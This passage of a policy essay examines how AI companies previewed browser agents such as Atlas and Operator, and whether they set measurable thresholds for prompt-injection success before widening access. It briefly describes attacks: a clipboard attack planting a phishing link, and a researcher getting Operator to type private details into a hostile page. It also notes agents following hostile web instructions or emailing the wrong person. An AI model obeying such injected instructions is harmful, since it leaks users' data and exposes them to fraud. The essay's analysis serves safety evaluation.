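Atlas is the clearest exception to the argument for a limited release, because OpenAI called its agent mode a preview but didn't first limit it to a small group of users. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) quotes a student who tested the browser before its release, but OpenAI didn't say how many early testers there were or what they found.

As evidence of safety, OpenAI cited thousands of hours of red teaming and the three-month-old system card for ChatGPT agent. It could reasonably treat ChatGPT agent as a preview for Atlas, since the two agents were similar and Plus users had had ChatGPT agent since July. Their use would have taught OpenAI what tasks people set and what mistakes the model makes. But ChatGPT agent worked on a remote computer, while Atlas's agent worked in the user's own browser. OpenAI itself listed access to signed-in sites and browsing history as new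 risks.

The clipboard attack on Atlas, published within two days of launch, shows why the difference mattered. An agent on a remote machine probably couldn't have put a phishing link on the user's clipboard, so even a long preview of ChatGPT agent would not have revealed the flaw. If OpenAI had first released Atlas to 1,000 users, it might have learned of the flaw while far fewer people were exposed.

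OpenAI also learned about Atlas after the launch, but its main example came from its own laboratory. OpenAI says its automated attacker prompted the December security update. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections. It also quotes Rami McCarthy, a researcher at the security company Wiz, who considered this kind of automated training useful but not enough on its own.

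### Did anyone set a numerical threshold?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic announced in advance an attack success rate or error rate that its agent had to reach before access could widen. Anthropic came closest with "much closer to zero". A fall from 11.2% to either 5% or 0.1% might have satisfied that wording.

OpenAI did have release limits for other dangers. Its Preparedness Framework graded models' risks in weapons, cybersecurity, persuasion and autonomy, and OpenAI could deploy only those that scored "medium" or below after safeguards. Operator scored medium for persuasion and low for the rest. None of the four grades measured whether the agent followed instructions from hostile web pages or emailed the wrong person, so Operator could have done both often and still qualified for release.

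One of these grades, for autonomy, had a numerical threshold. To rate above "low", Operator had to succeed more than 10% of the time on each of three main tasks. It succeeded 60% of the time at renting a powerful cloud computer, or 80% with more detailed prompts, and 0% on the other two tasks. OpenAI ran each task only ten times, and an agent with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten runs about 35% of the time. The test was therefore imprecise, but outsiders could see what the threshold was and whether Operator had crossed it.

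By July 2025 OpenAI was treating ChatGPT agent as "High" for biological and chemical capability, and released it with extra safeguards. The January limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so a model rated "High" for capability could still have met it if its safeguards reduced the risk enough. The release therefore doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI had relaxed its standard.

A company has good reasons to hesitate before setting a maximum success rate for prompt injection attacks. Anthropic measured rates from 0.21% to 16.7% for Opus 4.5, depending on the test, with apparently the same safeguards. The model would have met a 1% threshold on one test and missed it by a wide margin on another. A fixed test also gets easier over time as the company trains its models on similar attacks.

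These are reasons to specify the test along with the number. A company could promise, for example, to widen access only when new attackers who have studied the current model succeed in fewer than 2% of scenarios within ten attempts. It could set a separate limit for mistakes during the preview. If 21,000 tasks produced no serious harm, and the company would have noticed any, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one in 7,000. The company could still change its mind, but it would have to explain why.

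### Where companies have published data from real use

OpenAI planned from the start to collect evidence from Operator's users. It described automated and human review for new threats, and said it intended to track how well its safeguards worked. OpenAI therefore probably collected the missing figures but did not publish them, at least for the attacks and complaints it noticed.

A few published results do come from real use:

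- Anthropic reported that newer safeguards raised 15 times fewer false alarms in production traffic, but gave no totals.
- Microsoft listed faults from its preview of Copilot Actions, such as computers that wouldn't go to sleep, without saying how many people had them.
- OpenAI built some of its tests of refusals from real or representative ChatGPT conversations. They cover disallowed content, and not mistakes with a browser.
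- Chen and colleagues counted 58,036 pages with real injection attempts that a deployed browser agent had read.

The last comes closest to an incident count, but it covers only attempts.

Privacy may be one reason so little has been published, since an agent's screenshots may show a user's email or medical records. But *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) studied how individuals, organisations and OpenAI's own employees used the company's Codex without exposing their messages to researchers. Automated classifiers sorted the messages into anonymous totals, so no researcher had to read them. The study covers adoption and types of task. A similar method could count how often users stopped an agent, undid its work or complained about an action, although it would miss harm that nobody noticed.

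Security may be another reason. OpenAI withheld details of the attacks on ChatGPT agent to avoid helping future attackers. That justifies keeping a working prompt injection secret, but an attacker would gain little from learning that, say, 40 users in 100,000 had reported an unwanted purchase.

The best-documented safety lesson from a user of the Operator preview came from outside OpenAI's process. When Operator launched, Willison predicted that people would find new prompt injections once they could try it. Rehberger soon did, getting Operator to type private details into a hostile page. The attack stopped working after he told OpenAI about it. The preview had worked as the fourth premise requires, but the public knows this because Rehberger published his findings.
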